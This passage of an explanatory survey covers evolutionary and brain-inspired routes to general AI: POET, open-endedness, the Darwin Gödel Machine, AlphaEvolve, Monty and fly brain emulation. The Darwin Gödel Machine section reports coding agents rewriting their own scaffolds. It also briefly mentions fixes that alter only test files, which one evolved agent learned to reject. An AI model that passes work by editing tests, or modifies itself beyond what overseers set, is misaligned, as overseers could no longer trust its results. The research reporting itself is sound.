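| Llama, 8 billion | 8.1% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

The evolution strategy beat reinforcement learning on all seven models tested, even though reinforcement learning was tuned separately for each model and evolution used a single setting. It needed only 30 noisy copies of the model per step, while earlier work had used 10,000 or more for far smaller networks. This is surprising because each update can combine only 30 random directions out of billions. One possible explanation is that earlier training had left these models in a state where many different small changes improve their answers.

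Reinforcement learning has no exact gradient to follow here either. The reward arrives only after a complete answer, so PPO and GRPO also have to estimate which changes helped, by sampling different answers. The experiment therefore shows evolution outperforming other methods that rely on noisy estimates, mainly on one kind of puzzle. Gradient descent had already trained the models on text, and the results do not show that evolution could have done that training. Researchers also still use evolution to train smaller networks. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (Yu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes a line of work, running to 2026, that uses evolution instead of reinforcement learning to train networks that control optimisation programs.

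POET's advantage came more from the changing courses and the transfers between them than from the method that sets the weights. Its designers write that any reinforcement learning algorithm could replace the evolution strategy, and both the evolution strategy and PPO failed when applied directly to the later courses. POET chooses which course to invent next without using a gradient.

Clune's group has even used gradients to generate training data. Their *generative teaching networks* produce artificial examples for a student network. The program tests the student on a real task and uses its error to calculate how the teaching network should change the examples. Students learned to recognise handwritten digits four times faster from this data than from real digits. But the method needs a target task to measure error on. When the aim is to discover tasks nobody has thought of, there is no such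 error to reduce, so some form of trial and selection is harder to avoid.

### Why artificial worlds stop producing novelty

Clune blames the fixed part of the environment. Organisms or players can create new challenges for each other, but the rest of the world stays as people made it. A program that plays Go against itself can improve for a long time, but nothing in the game requires it to learn to drive or write poetry.

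POET evolves the courses along with the walkers, but the original version still ran out of new courses that its walkers could solve. In the 2020 follow-up, Wang and colleagues counted the new courses that each version created and later solved, excluding any that were too easy for earlier walkers. The original POET's count levelled off after about 20,000 iterations, because a handful of numbers described every course and only so many combinations were possible. The improved version drew its landscapes with small networks that NEAT could make more complex without limit. Its count was still rising after 60,000 iterations, which took 12 days on 750 processor cores. Wang and colleagues still expect it to stop rising eventually, because the walker's body cannot change and can physically cross only so many kinds of ground.

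The obvious remedy is a richer world. Clune wants a generator that could produce any possible learning environment, which he calls "Darwin Complete". But the space of all environments includes an enormous number of useless ones, and Clune concedes that searching it may be intractable. He also concedes that he does not know what score the generator should maximise.

The improved POET partly answers this by treating a course as new if it changes the ranking of the walkers. A walker that keeps one leg raised wastes energy and comes last on flat ground, but may come first among high stumps. This measure does not depend on stumps or gaps, so it could work in other worlds. But it doesn't distinguish important new skills from trivial ones, since a pointless challenge may also change the ranking.

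### The case for open-endedness

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness, the property these worlds lack. A system is open-ended for an observer if its products are both novel and learnable. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting the T-th product after seeing the first t.

- The system is novel if, whatever the observer has seen so far, some later product will be harder to predict: for every T there is a later T′ with a higher expected ℓ(t, T′).
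- It is learnable if seeing more products always helps: for a fixed T, the expected ℓ(t, T) falls as t grows.

Suppose that after seeing ten obstacle courses, an observer predicts the 20th with an error of 3 and the 40th with an error of 5. The higher error for the later course is a sign of novelty. If seeing 30 courses reduces the error for the 40th to 2, that is a sign of learnability. Static on a television fails the test because an observer who has learned its statistics has nothing more to discover. A television that keeps switching to unrelated random patterns fails because earlier patterns don't help the observer predict later ones.

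The definition also applies to the large training worlds that came after POET. AdA, a Google DeepMind agent, practised in a simulated world with 25 billion possible tasks, but its new abilities started to level off after about a month. Even a very large number of tasks apparently may not provide much that is new if they differ only in layout and simple rules.

Hughes and colleagues argue that superhuman AI must be open-ended because it would have to keep making discoveries that people had not made. A model trained on a fixed collection of data is not open-ended, since an observer who had learned the whole collection would eventually find nothing new in the model's output. They acknowledge that developers retrain models on new data, and that a model may combine ideas from its prompt in new ways if something outside the model can check the results. The argument is therefore strongest against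 training a model once on a fixed collection.

The paper by Hughes and colleagues gives less support to evolution than to Clune's third pillar. Evolutionary algorithms are only one of the four overlapping ways they suggest to build open-ended systems, alongside reinforcement learning, self-improvement and the automatic generation of tasks. One of their main examples of open-endedness is AlphaGo, which used gradient descent and self-play. Their conclusion is also about superhuman intelligence rather than AGI. A machine could match people at most existing tasks without being able to keep making discoveries indefinitely, although AGI would at least need to do research as well as people do.

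Their most practical suggestion is to use language models to judge which new problems are worth keeping, which would supply the score that Clune could not specify. Language models could do this because they have learned from human writing what people tend to find interesting. They can also make sensible changes to a program or a task, whereas random mutations mostly break it. Yu and colleagues trace this idea from artificial life to recent coding agents that modify themselves. It departs from Clune's hope of starting from almost nothing, because the search would begin with a model trained on a large part of what people have written.

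## The Darwin Gödel Machine and AlphaEvolve: evolving code with language models

Random mutations rarely improve a program. AutoML-Zero built learning algorithms from 65 operations. If an improvement needs three particular operations in a row, random choice would produce them about once in 65³ = 274,625 tries, and each operation would still need the right inputs. A language model can write all three lines at once because it has learned from human code which lines usually belong together. Yu and colleagues trace this use of language models to *Evolution through Large Models*, a project led by Joel Lehman. In *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that earlier self-modifying programs had to search through low-level code or raw network weights, where useful changes are much harder to find.

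Two systems from 2025 use this kind of mutation. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a programming assistant rewrites its own code. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve improves programs that people give it.

### One cycle of the Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the original Gödel machine's proofs with tests. Jeff Clune is one of the paper's senior authors. They started with a single coding agent, which is a language model inside a *scaffold* of prompts, tools and control code. This agent had two tools. One ran commands, and the other viewed files but could change a file only by overwriting all of it. The system then repeats five steps:

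1. It chooses a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A separate language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task the parent failed, along with the parent's code and the test results. It proposes one general improvement and writes it up as a request to a programmer.
3. The parent carries out the request on a copy of its own scaffold, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and on one benchmark the strongest agents go on to another 140.
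5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1 ÷ (1 + number of working children).

The first factor favours agents that score well, and the second favours agents that the search has not yet explored much. For an archive of three agents, the formula gives:

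| Score | Working children | First factor | Second factor | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 24% |
| 40% | 0 | 0.27 | 1 | 65% |
| 20% | 0 | 0.05 | 1 | 11% |

The best agent here is not the most likely to be chosen as a parent, because it already has four children. Even the weakest agent can still be chosen. That possibility mattered in the main experiment, where two of the eventual winner's ancestors scored lower than their own parents.

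The changes were the kind a human programmer might make. Some let the agent view part of a file and replace a single passage. Another made it check its own fixes and reject any that altered only test files. Later versions made several attempts at a task and asked a language model to pick the best. Although the changes were informed guesses, they often failed, and only 51.3% of the new agents on one benchmark could still edit code.

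### What 80 rounds achieved

Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified consists of problems that users reported in real Python projects, and Polyglot of programming exercises in several languages. On SWE-bench Verified, the system's success rate rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. The best human-designed open-source agent using the same language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 51.0% on the same 200 tasks. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the system's rate rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

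They also ran versions with parts removed. The Polyglot figures below come from the 50 tasks used during the search, so they differ from those for the full benchmark.

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Complete system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| No self-modification: the starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive: only the latest working agent survives | 23.0% | 14.0% |
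| Archive, but the best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

The archive made the largest difference. Without it, one bad change handicapped every later agent, and the Polyglot score didn't rise. Self-modification mattered less, since an agent that never improved at making changes still gained 19 points on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 30 for the full system, and 14 on Polyglot, compared with 24.

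The remaining difference may overstate the value of self-modification because the versions had different budgets. For the same number of rounds on SWE-bench Verified, a complete run cost about $22,000, while a run without self-modification or without the archive cost about $10,000. On Polyglot, the ten-point gap amounts to five tasks, although three runs of the complete system averaged 40.7% and varied little.

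Picking the highest of many noisy scores also favours lucky agents. The Polyglot winner fell from 38.0% on the search tasks to 30.7% on the full benchmark, which removed almost a third of its apparent gain. OpenAI audited part of SWE-bench Verified in 2026 and found many tests that reject correct solutions. These tests affect every version's score, so they cast more doubt on the absolute scores than on the comparison between versions. They can also mislead the search, because o1 may suggest fixes for correct solutions that were labelled as failures.

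### What stayed fixed

The language models' weights did not change. People wrote the rules for choosing parents and keeping children, and the agents could not edit them. Zhang and colleagues leave changing the weights and the rules to future work, including agents that rewrite their own training programs. None of Clune's three pillars evolved, because people supplied the network architecture, the learning algorithm and the training environments.

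Swapping the language model gives some idea of how much the model contributed. On Polyglot, the evolved agent scored 30.7% with o3-mini. The starting agent scored 32.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 35.6% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Changing the model therefore improved the score slightly more than 80 rounds of evolution did, and adding the evolved scaffold to either Claude model raised its score by little more than one point.

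SWE-bench Verified gave the opposite result. The starting agent scored 19.0% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no better than with the older Claude model, but the evolved scaffold raised the score to 59.5%. The starting agent had to overwrite a whole file to change one line, and a better model could not overcome that obstacle by itself. This is a serious disadvantage in real projects, where files are long, but it matters less in Polyglot exercises, which usually need one new file.

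### AlphaEvolve: a program and a scorer

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that evolves a program to solve a user's problem, without modifying its own code. The user supplies a working program, which may be very crude, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores the result. If the goal is to find a large graph with some property, for example, the function runs the program, checks that the resulting graph has the property, and returns the graph's size as the score.

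AlphaEvolve then picks a parent from its database, together with other programs for inspiration. A language model reads them with their scores and writes an edit. AlphaEvolve applies the edit, scores the new program and stores it. The 2025 version used two Gemini models, a fast one for many suggestions and a stronger one for occasional better ones. Like the Darwin Gödel Machine, AlphaEvolve does not train the models on the problem. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) contrasts this approach with methods that do.

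AlphaEvolve's predecessor, FunSearch, evolved a single function of up to 20 lines and needed millions of suggestions from small language models. AlphaEvolve can evolve hundreds of lines with thousands of suggestions. Larger models did not help FunSearch, but AlphaEvolve improves with better models. Novikov and colleagues changed several things between the two systems, so better models alone do not explain the thousandfold drop in suggestions.

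### Forty-eight multiplications

AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns matrix multiplication, a basic operation in computer graphics and neural networks. The ordinary way to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices takes eight multiplications of numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. He multiplied sums and differences of entries, so that one product could serve in several places. For example,

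a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂) + (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂ = a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂,

which is one entry of the answer. This entry still takes two multiplications, but Strassen's method uses both products again in other entries.

A 4 × 4 matrix is a 2 × 2 arrangement of 2 × 2 blocks, so applying Strassen's method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48, using complex numbers. Applied at six levels to multiply 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, AlphaEvolve's method uses about 12% fewer multiplications than Strassen's, since (48/49)⁶ is about 0.88.

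AlphaEvolve found the 48 products indirectly, by evolving a program that searched for them. The initial program used gradient descent, adjusting a table of coefficients to reduce its error. AlphaEvolve scored each version of the program by the fewest multiplications it reached and how reliably it reached them. Over 15 mutations, the language models made changes that included adding random noise to the search and a penalty for coefficients far from whole or half numbers. The result therefore depended on human-written code, learned models, evolution and gradient descent.

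According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), AlphaEvolve matched the best known result for 38 of 54 matrix sizes, improved on it for 14, and fell short for two. For some sizes, Novikov and colleagues got better results by putting their own ideas into the initial program.

Novikov and colleagues claim to be the first to reach 48 multiplications for complex matrices, but Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, mention an earlier announcement of a similar result. An earlier DeepMind system had reached 47, but only for arithmetic with two elements, 0 and 1. Dumas and colleagues used the symmetries of matrix multiplication to convert AlphaEvolve's method into one that needs only fractions and still takes 48 multiplications. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying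 4x4 matrices* (2026) refines that version.

The result is less useful in practice than the attention it received suggests. If additions count too, the first formula that Dumas and colleagues give uses fewer operations than the ordinary method, which takes roughly 2n³, only for matrices with more than about 3,400 rows.

### Other mathematics and Google's own systems

Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. Many of the improvements were tiny. On one of Paul Erdős's problems, for example, the bound fell from 0.380926 to 0.380924.

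A larger study, *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025), shows how closely AlphaEvolve's results depend on how its solutions are scored. The researchers asked for a construction that works for every whole number n, but scored it only on perfect squares. AlphaEvolve found optimal solutions for all the perfect squares. One of these programs was also optimal for some other numbers, but not all, and in some runs AlphaEvolve found a solution without identifying the principle behind it.

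Google reports that AlphaEvolve found a more efficient way to schedule work in the company's data centres, designed a simpler circuit that does the same job in the company's AI chips, and sped up the training of the language model that AlphaEvolve itself uses. Because the improved components run constantly, even small savings add up. Faster training could also help produce the next model, although people chose the task and decided what to do with the time saved. Google now offers AlphaEvolve to its cloud customers, according to Tamulevičius, a Google engineer.

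### From the Huxley-Gödel Machine to Group-Evolving Agents

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that an agent that programs well will also be a good parent, meaning that it will produce better agents when it modifies itself. Zhang and colleagues call this a key assumption, and it may be wrong, since an agent can solve many tasks and still make poor changes to itself. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which Schmidhuber's group introduced in late 2025, therefore selects parents by how well their descendants perform. Hyperagents, from 2026, also lets the agents edit the procedure that produces modifications. Yu and colleagues adopt this idea in a system where one agent rewrites both itself and a second agent, but they still choose parents by a fixed rule borrowed from the Darwin Gödel Machine.

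*Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) instead lets lineages learn from each other. Unlike animals, software can copy useful parts from unrelated lineages. The system picks two parent agents at a time and shows each one the code changes, logs and failures of both before they modify themselves. It reached 71.0% on SWE-bench Verified and 88.3% on Polyglot. A version modelled on the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which lineages did not share this information, reached 56.7% and 68.3% after producing the same number of agents.

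Both versions switched from Claude Haiku 4.5 to the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 partway through the search. The rise from 20.0% to 71.0% therefore reflects both evolution and a better model, and only the comparison between the two versions isolates the benefit of sharing. That benefit is large, but sharing also gives each agent more text to read, so it takes more computation for the same number of agents.

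### Evolution against plain sampling at equal cost

A simpler way to use a language model is to ask it for many programs and keep the best. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested this on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve's code is not public, so they used ShinkaEvolve, a similar open-source system, and its lead developer helped with the runs. They compared it with two methods:

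- *Independent sampling* asks for programs one after another, without showing the model any earlier attempts.
- *Sequential sampling* asks for a batch, then shows the model a random selection of the programs that ran and asks for another batch. It ignores their scores until the end.

Each method had a budget of $20 per problem and used models from the same Gemini family. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. The table shows results for four of the nine problems, along with AlphaEvolve's published results, which probably required a much larger budget.

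| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Sums and differences of sets (higher is better) | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Total radius of 26 circles packed in a square (higher is better) | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Equal spheres touching a central one in 11 dimensions (higher is better) | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

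Sequential sampling keeps inheritance and variation but drops selection by score. If it does as well as full evolution, selection contributes little and the language model's suggestions account for most of the result. This may not hold for every problem, since AlphaEvolve was far ahead of every $20 method on the spheres. A larger budget, more expert knowledge or a better search could each explain that lead.

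The way people stated a problem often mattered more than the search method. AlphaEvolve had improved the bound in one inequality from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the problem to allow more kinds of function, all three methods reached 0.3482 for the same $20, an improvement about 20 times as large. Expert advice in the prompt also helped. ShinkaEvolve found its best known circle packing in all three runs with the advice, but in only one of three without it.

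Sampling also did well on other tasks. On ten problems that required fast approximate solutions, each method wrote 50 programs, and both kinds of sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. In ten machine learning competitions, sequential sampling beat a purpose-built evolutionary system on six, but independent sampling matched it on only two, so seeing earlier attempts apparently helps on some tasks.

The results on scaffolds bear most directly on the Darwin Gödel Machine. Gideoni and colleagues had three automated methods design scaffolds for competition mathematics. All three chose scaffolds that did worse on new questions than asking the model five or ten times and taking the most common answer. The scores used to choose them were so noisy that much of the selection was luck. When the researchers retested the best candidates more thoroughly before choosing, even independent sampling found a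 good scaffold.

They ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem and did not test the Darwin Gödel Machine. They argue that the findings probably hold at larger budgets. They cite later work by George Tsoukalas and colleagues, in which a very simple method rivalled AlphaEvolve at proving open theorems in experiments that cost hundreds of dollars each.

### Evolution, seed or language model?

The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive is the best evidence here for the evolved route, since progress nearly stopped without it. But the version without an archive was a weak comparison, because each change built on the last and harmful changes accumulated. Making independent changes to the starting agent would also avoid that accumulation. Zhang and colleagues did not report a run that spent $22,000 on such changes and kept the best result, so it remains unclear whether the agents needed many generations or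 just many attempts.

The system is closer than AERA's S1 to Yudkowsky's idea of a seed program that rewrites itself, and self-modification added about ten points on each benchmark. But the seed is small only if one excludes the language model, which could already program before the first round. Unlike Turing's child machine, these agents started with a trained model and improved the tools it used.

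The results suggest that the strength of the language model matters most. The model proposes the changes, AlphaEvolve performs better with a stronger model, and plain sampling from the same models often rivals a more elaborate search. Search is still useful with a stronger model, because a scaffold can determine how much of the model's ability is usable, as the jump from 19.0% to 59.5% showed.

Both systems also depend on an automatic scorer. Novikov and colleagues exclude tasks that need manual experiments, and the Darwin Gödel Machine improves only at what its benchmarks measure. Zhang and colleagues suggest evolving the tasks along with the agents, as POET did with its obstacle courses.

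## The Thousand Brains Project and the case for copying the brain

The designers of AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine did not try to imitate a brain. Other researchers think imitation is the surest way to general intelligence, because brains are the only things known to have it. They disagree about how much to copy, and their projects fall into three broad degrees:

- *Borrowing a principle* takes one idea from the study of brains or animal behaviour and leaves the rest to engineering. Convolutional networks, which label photographs, are an example.
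- *Reproducing an organisation* copies how the brain divides up its work. The Thousand Brains Project builds its system from copies of a single module because its founder, Jeff Hawkins, thinks the cortex works this way.
- *Emulating a brain* means measuring the neurons and connections of an actual brain and running them as a program. Several groups have tried this, in simplified form, with the fruit fly.

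The more closely researchers copy the brain, the less theory and the more measurement they need. Someone who borrows a principle from the brain has to know which one matters, whereas a perfect emulation could reproduce a mind that nobody understands.

### The brain works, learns quickly and uses 20 watts

The simplest argument for copying the brain is that it works, but this doesn't identify which of its features produce intelligence. Brains also have blood vessels, folds and a need for sleep. Anyone who copies only part of a brain therefore needs a theory of what to leave out, and that theory may be wrong.

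A second argument is that people learn from little data. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, mentions a system that used more than ten million labelled examples to learn to answer questions about pictures. A child would have to ask a question every three seconds, day and night, for a year to get that many answers.

Zador, a neuroscientist, thinks that much of what animals can do is innate, and he does not conclude that children have a far better learning algorithm. Colts walk within hours of birth, and deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents. He sees evolution as an outer round of learning that passes its results on through the genome, so the training of a neural network corresponds to evolution and childhood together. Measured that way, the brain uses a huge amount of data, drawn from the lives of quadrillions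 of ancestors and their competitors. The argument from data therefore supports copying the brain's inborn structure more than copying its learning rule.

The third argument for copying the brain is that it uses little energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, or 3.5 megawatt-hours over twenty years. David Patterson and colleagues estimated in 2021 that training GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took about 1,290 megawatt-hours, nearly 370 times as much. But a company can train a model once and then run any number of copies, while every person has to learn from the beginning. The brain's efficiency also depends on its physical material. A faithful simulation of neurons on ordinary chips would not share that efficiency, and could use far more energy than a network with no biological detail. An AGI that used energy less efficiently than a brain would cost more, but it could still be generally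 intelligent.

### How Monty recognises a mug

Hawkins, who earlier founded the handheld computer company Palm, builds on the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle's proposal that the neocortex, the outer layer of a mammal's brain, consists of many copies of one basic circuit, the cortical column. In his Thousand Brains Theory, Hawkins adds that each column learns models of whole objects, even though it senses only a small patch at a time. As the eye or finger moves, the column combines these sensations by keeping track of where on the object each one occurred.

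In *Thousand-Brains Systems*, Leadholm, Clay and colleagues (2025) tested the first software built on this theory, which they named Monty after Mountcastle. Monty's sensor modules extract a surface's location, tilt, curvature and colour from a small patch of a camera image. Its learning modules, which play the role of columns, store this information and use it to recognise objects. A motor system moves the sensors. Monty contains no simulated neurons, so it copies the supposed organisation of the cortex but not its circuits.

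To learn a mug, Monty moves its sensor over the surface and stores each observation at a point in a three-dimensional coordinate system that belongs to the mug. To recognise an object later, a learning module keeps a long list of guesses. Each guess names an object, its rotation and the sensor's present position on it. When the sensor moves, the module updates every guess:

new position on the object = old position + R⁻¹ × movement,

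where R is the guessed rotation, and R⁻¹ undoes it so that the movement is expressed in the object's own coordinates. Suppose the sensor starts on a smooth curved surface, moves four centimetres to the right and finds a rim:

| Guess | Where the movement leads | Prediction | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright mug | further round the side | smooth wall | falls |
| Mug lying down, top to the right | up towards the top | rim | rises |
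| Ball | further round the ball | smooth surface | falls |

A mismatch in the surface's tilt or curvature directions can lower the evidence for a guess, but a mismatch in colour can't. Monty therefore relies mainly on shape, as people do. It stops when one guess is ahead of all others by a set margin. If several rotations of the same object fit equally well for long enough, it classifies the object as symmetrical.

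Monty can also choose its movements. If the two leading guesses are a mug and a soup can, it lines up the two stored models, finds the point where they differ most, and moves the sensor to where the mug's handle would be.

With several sensors, the learning modules combine their evidence by voting. Suppose one module estimates that its sensor is on the rim of a mug, and a second sensor is five centimetres below the first. The first module calculates which part of the mug the second sensor should be touching and sends this to the second module, which raises its evidence only for estimates that put its sensor near that place. Two modules that both detect features found on mugs reinforce each other only if their positions fit the same mug. In the experiments, adding modules greatly reduced the number of movements needed and left accuracy about the same.

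### What the results compare

Leadholm and colleagues trained Monty on computer models of 77 household objects, each in 14 rotations. They then tested whether it could identify each object and its orientation.

| Test condition | Correct object | Median error in rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar rotations | 98.6% | 0° |
| Sensor noise added | 95.1% | 3° |
| New rotations | 93.0% | 4.5° |
| Noise and new rotations | 88.1% | 6° |
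| The same, with every object coloured blue | 73.1% | 7° |

Monty's training did not include noise, the new rotations or the blue objects. The result in the last row is impressive because several of the objects differ mainly in what is printed on them.

Monty was compared with *vision transformers*, neural networks that take in a whole image at once. After a single view of each object, Monty recognised about 50% of them in new rotations, and a transformer trained from scratch recognised about 30%. Random guessing would get 1.3% right. A transformer already trained on 14 million photographs matched Monty at naming objects but was worse at judging their rotation. When the objects were introduced one at a time, the transformer forgot earlier ones as it learned new ones, while Monty forgot little. Monty also needed about 528 million times fewer operations to learn than the pre-trained transformer,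 counting the transformer's earlier training.

That ratio compares systems that differed in both training and built-in knowledge. The transformer's earlier training covered 21,000 categories of photograph and can be reused for many other tasks, while Monty's covered 77 isolated objects in a simulator. Monty also received exact depth, surface directions calculated by hand-written code, and the correct name and rotation of each object while it learned. The transformer got depth and labels too, but it had to learn three-dimensional geometry from flat images, whereas Monty's designers had built geometry in.

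The built-in geometry may explain most of the advantage. Robots have long found their position on a map by tracking many guesses and dropping those that their sensors contradict, and Leadholm and colleagues acknowledge that Monty's method is closely related. They name a 2014 robot system that recognised objects in a similar way. Comparing Monty with such a system would show how much the ideas about columns add, but they compared it only with transformers. Monty may also resist forgetting simply because it stores each object's points separately. They reply that earlier work with a fixed amount of storage also avoided forgetting, and that Monty's 4 million stored values are far fewer than the transformer's 86 million weights.

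The theory claims to explain much more than object recognition. Clay, Leadholm and Hawkins (2024), in *The Thousand Brains Project*, expect the same modules to model things "at any level of abstraction", and Hawkins thinks that people store mathematics and social concepts in coordinate systems too. Monty could not yet handle moving objects, or objects made of other objects, such as a cup with a logo. *The Thousand Brains Theory 2.0* (2025) proposes how connections between distant columns in the cortex might deal with composite objects, but it does not test the proposal in software. There is no evidence yet that a method for locating a sensor on a mug also works for abstract subjects such as mathematics.

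### The record of Hierarchical Temporal Memory

The Thousand Brains Project is Hawkins's second attempt to build AI by copying the brain. In his 2004 book *On Intelligence*, he argued that the cortex is mainly a memory that predicts what comes next, and in 2005 he co-founded the company Numenta to build software on that idea. The result was Hierarchical Temporal Memory (HTM).

HTM's best idea was a way to remember context. Take the sequences A-B-C-D and X-B-C-Y. A program can't predict whether D or Y comes next from the letter C alone. In HTM, each letter activates a group of columns, and each column contains several cells. The cells that fire for B depend on what came before, so B after A produces a different pattern from B after X. The difference carries over to C, so the network can predict the right ending. The network learns continuously by strengthening connections between cells that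 fire in succession.

Numenta's researchers applied HTM to streams of numbers. They reported that it predicted demand for New York taxis about as well as a standard neural network, and they used it to detect unusual behaviour in servers. In 2015 it had the best score on a benchmark for detecting such anomalies, but Numenta had designed the benchmark. Renjie Wu and Eamonn Keogh later argued that this benchmark and several others were too flawed to show progress. HTM never became competitive in vision or language, where deep learning was advancing fastest, and Numenta eventually turned to making ordinary deep networks more efficient.

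HTM's history is a reason to be cautious about Monty, because in both cases the developers reported good results on a narrow task that suited their method. It doesn't refute the approach, since Monty adds movement and coordinate systems, which HTM's sequence memory lacked, and a small group with little computing power could hardly have matched the large laboratories even with a better theory. But after two decades, Hawkins's programme has not produced a system that outperforms the alternatives on a task other researchers consider important.

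### What fits in a genome

If much of an animal's ability is innate, the genome must carry it. Zador calculated how much a genome can hold. Human DNA has about 3 × 10⁹ letters of four kinds, so each letter holds at most two bits and the whole genome at most 6 × 10⁹ bits, which is less than a gigabyte. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with at least 1,000 connections each, or at least 10¹⁴ in total. Specifying the target of one connection takes log₂(10¹¹) ≈ 37 bits, so a list of 10¹⁴ connections would need 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 600,000 times what the genome can store. Zador calls this mismatch the *genomic bottleneck*.

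Smaller animals are different. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, do the same sum for the roundworm *C. elegans*. A similar estimate is possible for the fruit fly, using a recent map of 11.75 million connections and a genome of about 180 million letters:

| Animal | Neurons | Genome (bits) | Wiring list (bits) | List ÷ genome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
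| Roundworm | 302 | 2 × 10⁸ | 9 × 10⁴ | 0.0005 |
| Fruit fly | 170,000 | 3.6 × 10⁸ | 2 × 10⁸ | 0.6 |
| Human | 10¹¹ | 6 × 10⁹ | 3.7 × 10¹⁵ | 600,000 |

A worm's genome could specify every connection between its neurons, and a fly's could just about do so if it encoded nothing else. A human genome is too small for this, so it has to contain rules, such as "connect to your four nearest neighbours", that apply to huge numbers of neurons.

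Zador takes this as an argument for innate structure. He argues that over hundreds of millions of years, evolution selected wiring rules that let animals act at birth and learn the right things quickly, and that AI researchers should look for similar rules. He suspects that the bottleneck even helps, because rules that must be short are likely to be general. For example, the visual and auditory cortex have similar wiring.

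The futurist Ray Kurzweil drew the opposite conclusion from almost the same figures. In 2010 he estimated that the genome compresses to about 50 million bytes, half of which concern the brain, and compared that half to a million lines of code. On this view, a mind grows from a small set of instructions that a software company could write. The estimate fits Turing's hope that a child's brain contains little mechanism.

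Kurzweil is right that the starting program can be short compared with the finished brain, but a short program may still be very hard to find. Knowing that a password is only twenty characters long, for example, is little help in guessing it. The biologist PZ Myers objected to Kurzweil that the genome also depends on living cells to carry it out. The genome specifies proteins, and a brain develops through the interactions of those proteins and cells, so a programmer would have to reproduce much that the genome's length doesn't measure. Kurzweil's calculation limits how much detailed wiring can be innate. The two camps disagree about how good the innate rules are and how much work it would take to discover them, and the calculation doesn't show either.

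Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues tested the idea that a bottleneck produces useful rules. They trained a network with 600,000 weights to read handwritten digits. A "genome" network with about 2,000 weights then learned to generate the larger network's weights from labels attached to each pair of neurons. They trained the two networks alternately, both with gradient descent.

The small network could produce a large one that read 94% of digits correctly before any training, compared with 98% for a fully trained network. Even when the small network was 1,038 times smaller than the large one, accuracy was 79%, so a short code can hold a specific skill. On colour photographs of ten kinds of object, a "genome" 92 times smaller than the network gave 76% accuracy, compared with 89% after full training.

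The networks generalised less well than hoped. They started out better but did not learn any faster. A network that could read digits before any training was slightly slower than a random one at learning to recognise clothes. Transfer from photographs to house numbers worked better when only the first two layers came from the genome, and passing on the last two layers did harm. This fits Zador's view that inheritance should supply general scaffolding, but a tight bottleneck evidently doesn't guarantee that it will.

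### Fruit flies in software

Whole brain emulation would copy a finished brain connection by connection, without the need to discover any rules. The fruit fly is the best test so far, because researchers have mapped the wiring of its entire brain and nerve cord. Such a map, called a *connectome*, records which neurons connect and through how many synapses. Software can predict from the images used to make the map whether each neuron excites or inhibits others.

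According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025), early whole-brain models had to infer their wiring from about 15% of the fly's neurons and could predict little about specific cells. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024), Philip Shiu and colleagues used a much more complete map of over 125,000 neurons. Every neuron in their model follows the same simple rules, adding up its inputs, slowly leaking charge, and firing at a threshold. When they activated the model's sugar sensors, it correctly predicted which neurons take part in feeding, and they confirmed other predictions in living flies. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram* (2024), Seung used wiring alone to propose that six cell types help flies see shapes, but this still needed testing.

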